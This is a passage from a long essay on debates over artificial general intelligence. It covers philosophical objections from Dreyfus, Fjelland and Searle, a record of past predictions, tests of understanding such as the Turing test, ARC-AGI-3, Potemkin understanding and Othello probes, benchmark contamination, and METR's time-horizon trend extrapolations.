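### Fjelland on tacit and causal knowledge

The Norwegian philosopher Ragnar Fjelland revived Dreyfus's argument in a 2020 article, *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*. He emphasised tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, which people cannot put into words and so cannot write into a program. Fjelland recognised that neural networks might seem to have made this objection obsolete, because they learn from examples instead of stated rules.

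So he added an argument about causes, based on the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl distinguishes seeing that two things go together from knowing what would happen if someone intervened. Suppose storms occur on 20% of days, but on 80% of the days when the barometer is low. Then

P(storm | barometer low) = 0.8, but P(storm | do(barometer low)) = 0.2.

The "do" means that somebody has forced the barometer's needle down, which has no effect on the weather. Records of barometer readings and storms are not enough to work out the probability of a storm after such an intervention. Fjelland argued that people learn about causes by acting on things from infancy. He said computers are not "in the world" because they have no bodies, childhoods or culture, and concluded that AGI is impossible in principle.

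Pearl's distinction is sound, but the conclusion also requires that machines learn only from passive records and cannot act. Text includes reports of experiments and plain statements that barometers do not cause storms, so it is not a passive record in the relevant sense. A system that writes a program, runs it and reads the error message is also intervening, although in a much smaller world than a child's. Fjelland could answer that this world is too small to learn general intelligence in. That may be true, but it is a claim about how much experience a machine needs, not about what is possible in principle.

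The sociologist Harry Collins raised a similar difficulty for Dreyfus. In *Embedded or embodied?* (Collins, 1996), he accepted Dreyfus's arguments and predictions but found three faults in the underlying position. Collins has often discussed Madeleine, a blind patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had cerebral palsy and had never used her hands, but she spoke fluently and knew a great deal from books others had read to her. Collins thinks a person can learn a language by living among its speakers, with very little of the bodily experience they talk about. Dreyfus answered that Madeleine still had a body, with a front and a back and feelings of comfort and pain. Her case makes it harder to say how much of a body is necessary, though it doesn't show that a system with no body could learn a language.

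### Predictions from both sides

The music forecast below and the other three from 1957 come from Simon's lecture. The remaining predictions include Simon's best-known one, from his 1965 book on automation, and a claim about table tennis that Dreyfus published in 1967 and Papert ridiculed.

| Who | When | Predicted outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | A computer is world chess champion within ten years | Missed; Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
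| Simon and Newell | 1957 | A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem within ten years | Missed; in 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | A computer writes music of considerable aesthetic value, in critics' judgment, within ten years | No clear success by 1967, and no agreed test |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Most theories in psychology are programs, or statements about programs, within ten years | Missed |
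| Simon | 1965 | Machines can do any work a man can do within twenty years | Missed |
| Dreyfus | 1965 | There will always be chess games that people can win and machines cannot | Wrong in practice |
| Dreyfus | 1965 | Translating natural language is "totally intractable" for digital computers | Right for decades, then wrong about performance |
| Dreyfus | 1965 | A chess player with a computer's help would be a formidable opponent | Right; in 2005 two amateurs with three computers won a tournament against grandmasters who also had computers |
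| Dreyfus | 1967 | A computer-controlled arm cannot be expected to move fast enough for table tennis | Wrong; in 2024 a Google DeepMind robot won 13 of 29 matches against people |
| Scientists whom Life magazine quoted | 1970 | A machine has the general intelligence of an average person in three to fifteen years | Missed |
| Landgrebe and Smith | 2019 | No computer can master human dialogue well enough to pass the Turing test | Wrong for five-minute conversations, since a language model passed in 2025 |
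| Larson | 2021 | Nobody can build a system that holds a basic conversation with current knowledge of AI | Wrong about performance; ChatGPT appeared in 2022 |
| Elon Musk | April 2024 | AI is smarter than the smartest human, probably in 2025 and within two years | No system had clearly met this by April 2026, and he named no test |
| Dario Amodei | October 2024 | "Powerful AI", better than Nobel laureates in most fields, could come as early as 2026 | Open; the word "could" makes it hard to refute |

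Some of these results depend on how one reads the prediction. Dreyfus was wrong about translation by the standard he set at the start of his report, where he put aside the question of whether robots were conscious and asked what behaviour a digital computer could produce. A follower could still say that today's programs translate without understanding, since Dreyfus classed translation with activities that require understanding a language in use.

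Landgrebe and Smith based their prediction on a mathematical argument that human dialogue varies too much for any program to master, and on the claim that nobody knew how to give a machine a personality and intentions. They allowed that computers could manage dialogue in narrow settings. They could object that five minutes of typed chat is also a narrow setting, and that a longer test would be harder. But present chatbots discuss almost any subject a user brings up, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that computers can manage only narrow settings.

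Of Simon's failed forecasts, the one about psychology came closest to being right. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that psychologists and mathematicians heavily criticized his lecture, but Simon went on treating programs that simulate thought as psychological theories. Many cognitive scientists now build computer models, but most theories in psychology never took that form.

### Dreyfus and Searle as predictors

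In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examine five well-known predictions in detail. They count any falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, and try to judge each one by what people knew at the time.

Armstrong and colleagues find Dreyfus's 1965 report remarkably prescient. He correctly expected the optimism of the time to fade and saw how much trouble ambiguity and context would cause. They think he was often right for the right reasons, and that his main fault was pushing his conclusions too far, for example by saying that nobody could work directly towards intelligent machines until they had something other than digital computers. Dreyfus later said he had never claimed that AI was impossible. Armstrong and colleagues disregard this because they judge predictors by their writing at the time.

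They contrast Dreyfus with the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field. The organisers proposed that ten people working for a summer could make a significant advance on problems such as getting machines to use language. They included some of the leading experts on computing and had broken the problem into parts, but they were badly wrong. Dreyfus was an outsider with no technical background in AI, so anyone judging by credentials would have wrongly believed the organisers over him.

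Searle is a harder case, because his Chinese room sets no limit on what a program can do. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless extract three predictions from the intuitions behind it:

1. Philosophical progress on the gap between syntax and semantics may help people to design better AI.
2. Researchers who credit simple symbol-manipulating programs with understanding will not succeed by that approach.
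3. Other things being equal, a project that uses brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that only copies what the mind does.

They judged the first two predictions correct, citing the move away from symbolic AI, and said in 2014 that it was too early to judge the third. This is generous to Searle, because although the move supports the second prediction, it happened mostly because other methods got better results, not because of philosophical progress on syntax and semantics. Searle's argument also applies to a neural network running on a computer, so he had no special reason to expect symbolic AI to do worse. The systems that have since come closest to human conversation run on ordinary digital chips, which counts somewhat against the third prediction, although nobody has run the fair contest it describes.

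Armstrong and colleagues also tested the predictions for 2009 that Ray Kurzweil had published in 1999. Nine volunteers assessed 172 statements and found 42% of them true or weakly true, which Armstrong and colleagues call impressive given how specific many were. In his own reviews, Kurzweil had credited himself with 102 out of 108 (94%) and 127 out of 147 (86%), so his measured accuracy depends heavily on who does the scoring.

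### Whether neural networks proved Dreyfus right

Dreyfus mainly criticised researchers for trying to write intelligence down as explicit facts and rules. He was right about this, since the systems that came to recognise faces, translate and converse learned to do so from examples, and their developers cannot state the rules they follow. In the teaching slides *Alchemy and AI*, Wollowski (2024) reviews the four areas where Dreyfus saw stagnation and says neural networks now outperform people in all but problem solving. That seems too strong for translation, where skilled translators still correct the output, but progress since 1965 has been enormous.

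Deep Blue won at chess mainly by counting out, the method Dreyfus had thought inadequate. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess in 2017 by playing against itself, used a neural network to select which moves to examine, so it was zeroing in or doing something with the same effect. It beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional programs, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second.

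Language models use a similar approach to a problem that Dreyfus thought would trap any digital computer. The meaning of a word depends on its context, and the context consists of other words whose meanings are also unsettled. A program that had to settle the meaning of every other word before it could settle any one of them could never start. A language model doesn't have to settle any word first, because it gives each word a provisional vector and adjusts it a little based on the words around it, repeating this through many layers.

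All of this runs on digital computers, which Dreyfus had said would never be good enough. He quoted a suggestion by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer that worked with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". This describes a neural network quite well, but engineers could simulate one on a digital computer instead of building a new machine. Dreyfus had granted that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical system that processes information. He dismissed simulating the brain this way because nobody knew its equations and solving them would take too long. He did not foresee that a much cruder imitation would be enough for so many tasks.

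Hubert Dreyfus later took neural networks seriously. In a 1988 article, he and his brother Stuart described two rival schools of AI, one based on logic and problem solving, the other on simulated neurons and learning. They had more sympathy for the second, but doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it had human needs, a human body and much of the human brain's structure. Hubert added a long assessment of neural networks to the 1992 edition of his book, *What computers still can't do* (Dreyfus, 1992).

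This later doubt has held up less well than his attack on rules. Language models have no needs or bodies, yet they generalise well enough to answer questions nobody has asked before. They also make some mistakes no person would make, as the brothers would have expected. Dreyfus was right about why symbolic programs failed, but he also believed he had found what every machine would lack. Larson and Fjelland adopted that belief, which made their forecasts less accurate.

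### What a few famous predictions can show

Almost every prediction of human-level AI whose date has passed has failed, and so have most of the claims that computers could never do some particular task. These failures are not a fair score for either side, because people remember the predictions for their boldness, and bold predictions fail more often than cautious ones. Four of Simon's predictions come from a single lecture, so they are hardly independent tests of his judgment. The choice of examples also changes the impression. When Dreyfus repeated Simon's 1957 forecasts in his 1972 book, he left out the one about music, which is the hardest to call a failure.

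Armstrong and colleagues also analysed a larger collection that avoids some of these problems, made up of 95 predictions from 1950 to 2012 that gave a date for human-level AI. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' predictions and 27 for non-experts'. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, and predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern. This is good evidence that experts at the time had no special ability to predict when AGI would arrive, but weaker evidence about forecasters in 2026, who can measure systems that already do much of what the older forecasters could only imagine.

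Machines have also been overcoming the barriers that sceptics named sooner. They overcame chess 32 years after Dreyfus's report and table tennis 57 years after his article, but the Turing test six years after Landgrebe and Smith's paper and basic conversation less than two years after Larson's book. Progress may have sped up, but recent sceptics were also writing about tasks that machines were already close to doing. These examples exclude barriers that remain, such as learning steadily on the job.

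The two sides' records are also hard to compare. A prediction that names a year can turn out right or wrong, but "never" can only be proved wrong, and "not this year" will usually be right regardless of what the person saying it knows. If AGI arrives in 2040, a sceptic who has said "not this year" every year since 1957 will have been right 83 times out of 84, a far better record than Simon's, but he will have given no warning about 2040.

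## Tests of whether AI systems understand

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues conclude that current language models are already generally intelligent by any reasonable standard. The philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers who replied disagree about what the models' test results show and whether any test result could show general intelligence.

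### The Nature comment

Chen and colleagues look for increasingly demanding evidence instead of relying on one decisive test. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes three tiers of this evidence. The lowest covers the abilities needed to pass the Turing test, such as basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues say that leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that demanding the third would be unfair because hardly any human reaches it.

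Chen and colleagues argue from performance to intelligence by inference to the best explanation, which is close to what Peirce called abduction. People infer that others understand from their conversation and problem solving, without looking inside their heads, because intelligence explains these better than anything else does. Chen and colleagues want the same standard for machines, so they reject requirements they think nobody would impose on a person or an alien. For example, they say an oracle that only answered questions would be intelligent even though it never set its own goals, and that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took one.

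Readers at Daily Nous thought Chen and colleagues dismissed some of these requirements too easily. Daniel Story pointed out that they define AGI by human tasks, then call it anthropocentric to expect a machine to do the tasks that involve a body. Will Conner objected that general intelligence plausibly requires forming new goals in unfamiliar situations, which the oracle example doesn't address. The dispute matters for forecasts because an oracle could be generally intelligent in Chen and colleagues' sense without meeting the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires AGI to be highly autonomous.

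### Whether people and models are comparable

Tim Maudlin, the philosopher who imagined the giant look-up table, objected that Chen and colleagues' inference ignores where the answers came from. A shopper can recognise real fruit at a glance, but she should be less confident if she knows people have been making convincing imitations. Similarly, he argued, we can reasonably infer intelligence from a person's answers but not from the same answers given by a machine built to produce them.

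In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, the pharmacologist Alfredo Vannacci (2026) argues that the human brain is a black box but language models are not. Nobody fully understands how the brain produces thought, so he considers intelligence the best available explanation for what people do. But engineers know that language models work by statistically predicting the next piece of text, and he regards this as a sufficient explanation of their behaviour. To establish AGI, in his view, researchers would have to show that a system's known mechanism could not fully account for what it does.

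The trouble, as with Larson's argument about induction, is that the way a model was trained doesn't settle how it produces its answers. Leon Bergen, who wrote the comment with three others, says that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. Vannacci rightly replies in *Intelligenza umana e LLM* that a system can be complex without being mysterious. However, his condition for AGI looks impossible to meet, because the mechanism of any computer accounts for everything it does. If neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, the same condition would remove the reason for calling people intelligent. Vannacci could answer that people would still be intelligent, since the concept of intelligence comes from them, but then a known mechanism would no longer be what disqualifies machines.

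Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, object mainly to the evidence. They say that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar conditions, and that Chen and colleagues have replaced that meaning with high scores on tests that developers can train for. They also cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. That figure is a forecast, and firms can be slow to adopt a capable technology, so it is weak evidence about what the systems can do.

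Critics argue that similar behaviour can come from different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from those without, even photographs they had never seen, but nobody concluded that they reasoned as people do. Loru and colleagues (2025) had people and language models rate the reliability of news sources, and their ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models gave confident answers even when told in the input that the evidence was uncertain.

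That finding is useful evidence against treating the two as equivalent. But Loru and colleagues discovered the difference by observing behaviour more closely, so the finding doesn't support Quattrociocchi and colleagues' further claim that similar behaviour provides "no insight" into the processes underneath. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also appeal to the original meaning of AGI, which is awkward because they cite Legg and Hutter, whose definition depends entirely on what an agent achieves.

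### The Turing test

Chen and colleagues base their lowest tier partly on an experiment by two other researchers in San Diego, Jones and Bergen (Benjamin Bergen, a cognitive scientist, not Leon Bergen). In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), an interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then had to decide after five minutes which was the person. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and analysed 1,023 games.

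Some models received a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with background information such as recent news. Others also received the persona of a quiet 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang and doesn't know very much. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check whether interrogators were paying attention. The table shows how often interrogators chose each machine over the real person.

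| System | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

If interrogators could not tell the difference, they would choose the machine as the human about half the time. In both groups, they chose GPT-4.5 with the persona significantly more often than that, so they were more likely to think it human than the person it was competing against. This test was harder than the one in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), where each interrogator talked to only one partner. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real humans 67% of the time.

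Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that programs pass Turing tests by exploiting superficial cues and gullible judges. Their example is Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy so that judges would excuse its mistakes. GPT-4.5's persona resembles this trick, and without the persona the model failed the test with the students. But the interrogators were not gullible enough to mistake ELIZA for a human often, and a machine has to seem more human than an actual person to win.

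The questions asked are a better reason for caution. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the best clues that a witness was human. A machine can therefore fail the test by knowing too much, which makes it a poor measure of intelligence, and Jones and Bergen themselves call it a test of humanlikeness. Their result shows that a language model can pass for a person in a short conversation with a stranger, but not how well the same model would do at the expert tasks in the comment's second tier.

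### Games without instructions

François Chollet has long objected that ordinary benchmarks measure skill, not intelligence. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) explains, he thinks developers can make a system skilled with enough training data, without giving it any general ability to reason. His ARC-AGI tests are meant to set tasks that a system has not practised. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces the latest version, which consists of small video games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely only on basic ideas, such as objects persisting and colliding.

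The score for each level depends on how many actions the player needs:

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

Here h is the number of actions taken by a typical person who finished the level, and a is the number taken by the AI. A system that needs twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. In a game with five levels, the first level counts for 1/15 of the total and the last for 5/15. A system that finished only the easy first level of every game, as efficiently as a person, would score 6.7%.

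At the release in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. The ARC Prize Foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games. It gave each game to ten members of the public and kept only those that at least two of them completed, so the 100% figure does not measure how a typical person would score. Even so, the best models were failing at games that untrained people could finish in a few minutes.

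Some of the gap came from the test's harness, the software around a model that determines what it sees, what it remembers and which tools it can use. With a harness that researchers had designed around a few of the public games, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The Foundation concluded that the models could see the grids well enough, and that specially built harnesses don't carry over to unfamiliar games. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) instead identifies perception as the main difficulty. The 97.1% score shows that perception wasn't the obstacle in that game, but it may be in others.

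In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the models' difficulty with the benchmark to memory. The official set-up did not retain a model's reasoning from one turn to the next. OpenAI turned on two general settings, one that retained the reasoning and one that condensed long histories, and its model GPT-5.6 Sol then solved all six levels of one game. No model on the leaderboard had got past the first level of that game. A person playing the game remembers what she was thinking, so it seems fair to let a model do so too.

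GPT-6 Astra did far better in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its score as 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model keep notes, and 99.9% with a harness that also preserves its reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing the second figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol used the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%. TNW also reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the harness that preserves reasoning with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than with maximum effort in the standard harness.

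The improvement was large on either harness. According to ARC Prize, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels and wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games in its own shorthand. Anyone who had cited the March scores as proof that language models cannot learn new tasks by trial and error would have been proved wrong within six months. The games are still simple, with a handful of possible actions and nothing that changes while the player thinks. They also don't test whether a system remembers what it learned a month later.

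### Leaked questions and faulty tests

A benchmark is contaminated if a model's training data includes the benchmark's questions or answers, or very similar ones. A high score may then come from memorization. Contamination can happen without cheating, because developers train models on so much of the internet that published questions are likely to be included.

Keeping the questions secret helps, but may not be enough. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that developers, deliberately or not, trained their models on huge numbers of puzzles resembling those in its first two tests. A model can generate such puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and be trained on the reasoning that worked. The Foundation cites an answer in which Google's Gemini 3 correctly referred to the colours green and magenta, although the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC-AGI or its colour code. This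 shows that Gemini's training included the format, but not that it included the secret puzzles. The Foundation made the secret games in ARC-AGI-3 deliberately unlike the public ones, which makes training on similar games less useful but can't rule it out.

Some tests have the opposite problem and mark correct answers wrong. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from software projects. A model must fix a bug from a description, and automatic tests then check the repair. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82) had tests that rejected correct solutions. A test might, for example, require a detail that the bug report never mentioned. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and it concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability.

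The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected problems that models found hard. But the 82 faulty problems are 16% of all 500, so a programmer who solved every problem correctly could score as low as 84%. A model that had memorised the original repairs could score higher than the programmer, because it would know the details that the faulty tests require.

Landgrebe and Smith use OpenAI's audit in their case against AGI. The audit supports their distrust of benchmark scores and is a reason to discount claims of progress that rely on this benchmark. However, the faulty tests made models look worse than they were, the leaked problems made them look better, and the audit doesn't establish which effect was larger. The benchmark's flaws also don't show that models lack the ability it was meant to measure.

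Testers can sometimes detect memorisation by changing or removing part of a question. A model that still answers correctly without the information it should need may have memorised the answer. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite medical studies by Gu and colleagues (2025) in which models kept answering correctly after the researchers removed key information, yet became unreliable after minor changes to the question.

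### Explaining a concept and using it

Other researchers look for mistakes that a person who understood would not make. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis, Bec Weeks, Keyon Vafa and Sendhil Mullainathan argue that a teacher can infer from a few right answers that a student understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, which good questions expose. If a model can misunderstand in ways that no person would, it may answer the same questions correctly without having the concept. They call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

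"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. They then had to recognise examples of the concepts, produce new ones and edit existing ones. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then acknowledged that it didn't rhyme. After defining a concept correctly, the models failed 40% of the time both at producing examples and at editing them. They were wrong about 27% of the time when recognising examples, which the paper reports as 55% on a scale where 100% means doing no better than a coin flip.

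People, too, can know a definition without being able to apply it, as with the many students who can define a sonnet but could not write one. Mancoridis and colleagues assume that people who define these concepts correctly would rarely make the same mistakes, an assumption that itself needs evidence from people. Their most striking finding doesn't depend on this assumption, because it compares each model only with itself. They asked models to produce an example of a concept and then to say whether it was one. GPT-4o often contradicted itself, scoring 64% on a similar scale, while OpenAI's o3-mini, which works through a problem before it answers, scored about 3%. A model that contradicts itself as often as GPT-4o doesn't have a stable grasp of the concept, but the difference between the two suggests that only some language models have this weakness.

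*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related failure, in which a model encodes the information it needs for a task but follows a familiar association instead of using it. It is hard to say whether such a model understands, because it has the relevant knowledge in one sense and lacks it in another. Similarly, *Turing cycles* describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of abilities and says that the question of whether AI has it has no single answer.

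### The Tower of Hanoi

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, tested models that write out their reasoning before answering. The researchers used puzzles whose difficulty they could raise one step at a time. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The minimum number of moves for n discs is 2ⁿ − 1, which is 31 for five discs and 1,023 for ten.

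"The Illusion of Thinking" (Shojaee et al., 2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, which involves moving a stack of discs between pegs. The models did well on easy versions, but their accuracy fell to zero as the number of discs grew. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the correct procedure didn't help much. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason through problems step by step.

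Accumulated small errors may explain part of the collapse. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, it has an 88% chance of finishing a seven-disc Tower of Hanoi without a mistake, a 36% chance with ten discs, and practically no chance with fifteen, which takes 32,767 moves. A person would probably slip long before that, even if she understood the puzzle. But this does not explain all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but failed a river-crossing puzzle that needs only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that its training data contained fewer examples of that puzzle.

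Alex Lawsen published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as an author. It objected that some answers were too long for the models to write out, and that models could instead write a short program to solve the puzzle. It also pointed out that the river-crossing test included puzzles with no solution and marked models wrong for not solving them. Lawsen later said the reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes, but the objection about impossible puzzles was correct.

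In July 2025, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues retested reasoning models on river-crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi. The models solved very large river-crossing puzzles when the researchers used only ones that had solutions. In the Tower of Hanoi, the models still began to fail at about eight discs even when they could answer in stages, so the length of the answer was not the whole problem. In November, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues built a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, making more than a million moves without an error. They divided the work among many copies of a small language model, each of which chose a single move by a method the researchers supplied, and used voting to remove mistakes.

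That system shows that unreliability over long tasks need not stop developers from automating them. But people found the method and organised the work, so it's not evidence that the models could have done either themselves. Whether that matters depends on the definition of AGI. Someone who wants a long job done can count the whole system, while someone asking whether the language model reasons has to separate the model's contribution from its designers'.

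### Looking inside a network

Maudlin, like Quattrociocchi and colleagues, wants evidence about the process behind the answers. Researchers can collect some, because they can record and alter everything that happens inside a network. In Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), one commenter suggests that studying a network's internals is more useful than arguing about whether models merely interpolate between examples. Interpolation is hard even to define when the examples are a large part of the internet. He thinks a better question is whether a model contains an organised representation of the world that it uses to produce its answers.

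In the best-known experiment of this kind, published in 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The network never saw a board or the rules, but when it continued games, only about 0.01% of its moves were illegal. It did nearly as well when the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. A network that had only memorised games would have failed on those games.

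Li and colleagues then trained a second, much smaller program, called a probe, to read the state of the board from the first network's internal activity. The probe was wrong about 1.7% of squares, compared with 26% when they used an untrained network. This showed that the information was present but not that the network used it, so they altered the internal activity to match a board with one piece changed. The network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the representation was simpler than it had first appeared. The network recorded whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white.

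Othello has simple rules, and the network played millions of games. A 2024 study by Keyon Vafa and colleagues suggests that good performance doesn't always come with a good internal model. They trained a network on taxi routes in Manhattan, and it gave valid directions almost every time. But the street map implied by its directions contained streets that could not exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, forcing the network to find detours, its accuracy fell to about 67%. Chen and colleagues say that having a world model only requires being able to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. By that standard, the taxi network didn't have a good one, though its directions for ordinary trips didn't reveal this.

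### Which philosophical claims a test can reach

The Othello network counts against the strongest version of Bender and Koller's argument that a system cannot learn meaning from form alone. In that version, such a system learns only which symbols tend to follow which. The network received only strings of symbols, yet it recovered the arrangement of the board that those symbols described. Bender and Koller can still say that the network does not know that Othello is a game or that its symbols refer to squares on a board. It learned the structure of the board, and conceptual role theorists and their critics disagree about whether structure is enough for meaning.

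Experiments can also test Fjelland's claim that computers cannot learn about causes as people do. A player of ARC-AGI-3 has to discover what its actions cause, so Astra's score is evidence that a system without a body can learn some causes by intervening, at least in a world much simpler than a child's. In the discussion on his blog, the philosopher Brian Leiter argues that language models decide legal cases more like students than like judges, because they learn from written judgments, which leave out many of the real reasons for a decision. If he is right, models trained on text should keep failing to predict what experienced judges do, however well they write opinions, and experiments could check this too.

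The experiment with missing openings shows that at least one small network was not a look-up table, so Maudlin's table no longer represents every system that gives good answers. But a system that isn't a table may still not be intelligent, and Maudlin doesn't specify which kinds of process would be enough for intelligence. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) similarly argues that rising benchmark scores don't show that a system meets the structural requirements for general intelligence.

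None of these experiments can refute Searle's argument, because he assumed from the start that the room's answers were perfect. A representation of the board found inside a network would, on his argument, only be more symbols in the room. Feser replied to the *Nature* comment that performance results from intelligence but is not its essence, and no test score can refute that either.

Ross's argument that physical processes are indeterminate could also be applied to the probes. The researchers chose the labels "mine" and "yours", and Ross could say that nothing in the network makes its activity stand for pieces on a board rather than something else with the same structure. A follower of Ruth Millikan or David Lewis could reply that one set of labels explains the network's behaviour more simply than the others, and that scientists have no other basis for saying what a brain cell responds to.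 More experiments could make the labels more precise, but they would not settle the disagreement about what representation requires.

Consciousness is even harder to test for. Research by Gurnee and colleagues (July 2026) on the internal workings of language models concerns a shared workspace, a common store of information that many parts of a system can use. In the 1980s, the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that a similar workspace makes information conscious in people. Anyone who accepts his theory as an account of consciousness in general would have to take a workspace in a machine seriously as evidence of consciousness. Anil Seth would not have to, because he thinks consciousness may depend on being alive. Asking a model whether it is conscious does not help, because developers have trained models to deny it, as another commenter at Leiter Reports notes.

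A reader at Daily Nous asked Maudlin whether a machine's performance alone could ever persuade him that it was intelligent. "Just on the basis of the output? No, of course not," he replied. His view, like Searle's argument, gives no basis for predicting what machines will fail to do.

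## Trend extrapolations and the objections to them

People who expect AGI within a few years usually extrapolate from how fast benchmark scores have risen. The most cited trend comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR measures the length of tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the tasks take skilled humans. This length is called the model's time horizon.

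### How METR fits the curve

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It pays professionals to do a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task, usually six times. METR fits a curve to the agent's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

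Here t is the time a person needs for the task. The number h is the 50% horizon, since a task with t = h gives a probability of one half. The number β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Rearranging the curve, as METR (2026) does, gives the horizon for any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of 4 hours.

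The term "time horizon" misleads people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new results, explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeds at a third, always fails at a third, and has mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems also don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up.

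To find a doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of the leading models' horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line. A straight line on such a chart means the horizon doubles at regular intervals. In its 2025 paper, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and found a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, compared with 109 days on the old collection (METR 2026). In April, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and a colleague at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months.

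### The edge of the test

On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that it had evaluated in March, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours". The same day, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, because measuring a model's horizon requires some tasks that the model fails, and METR had nearly run out of them.

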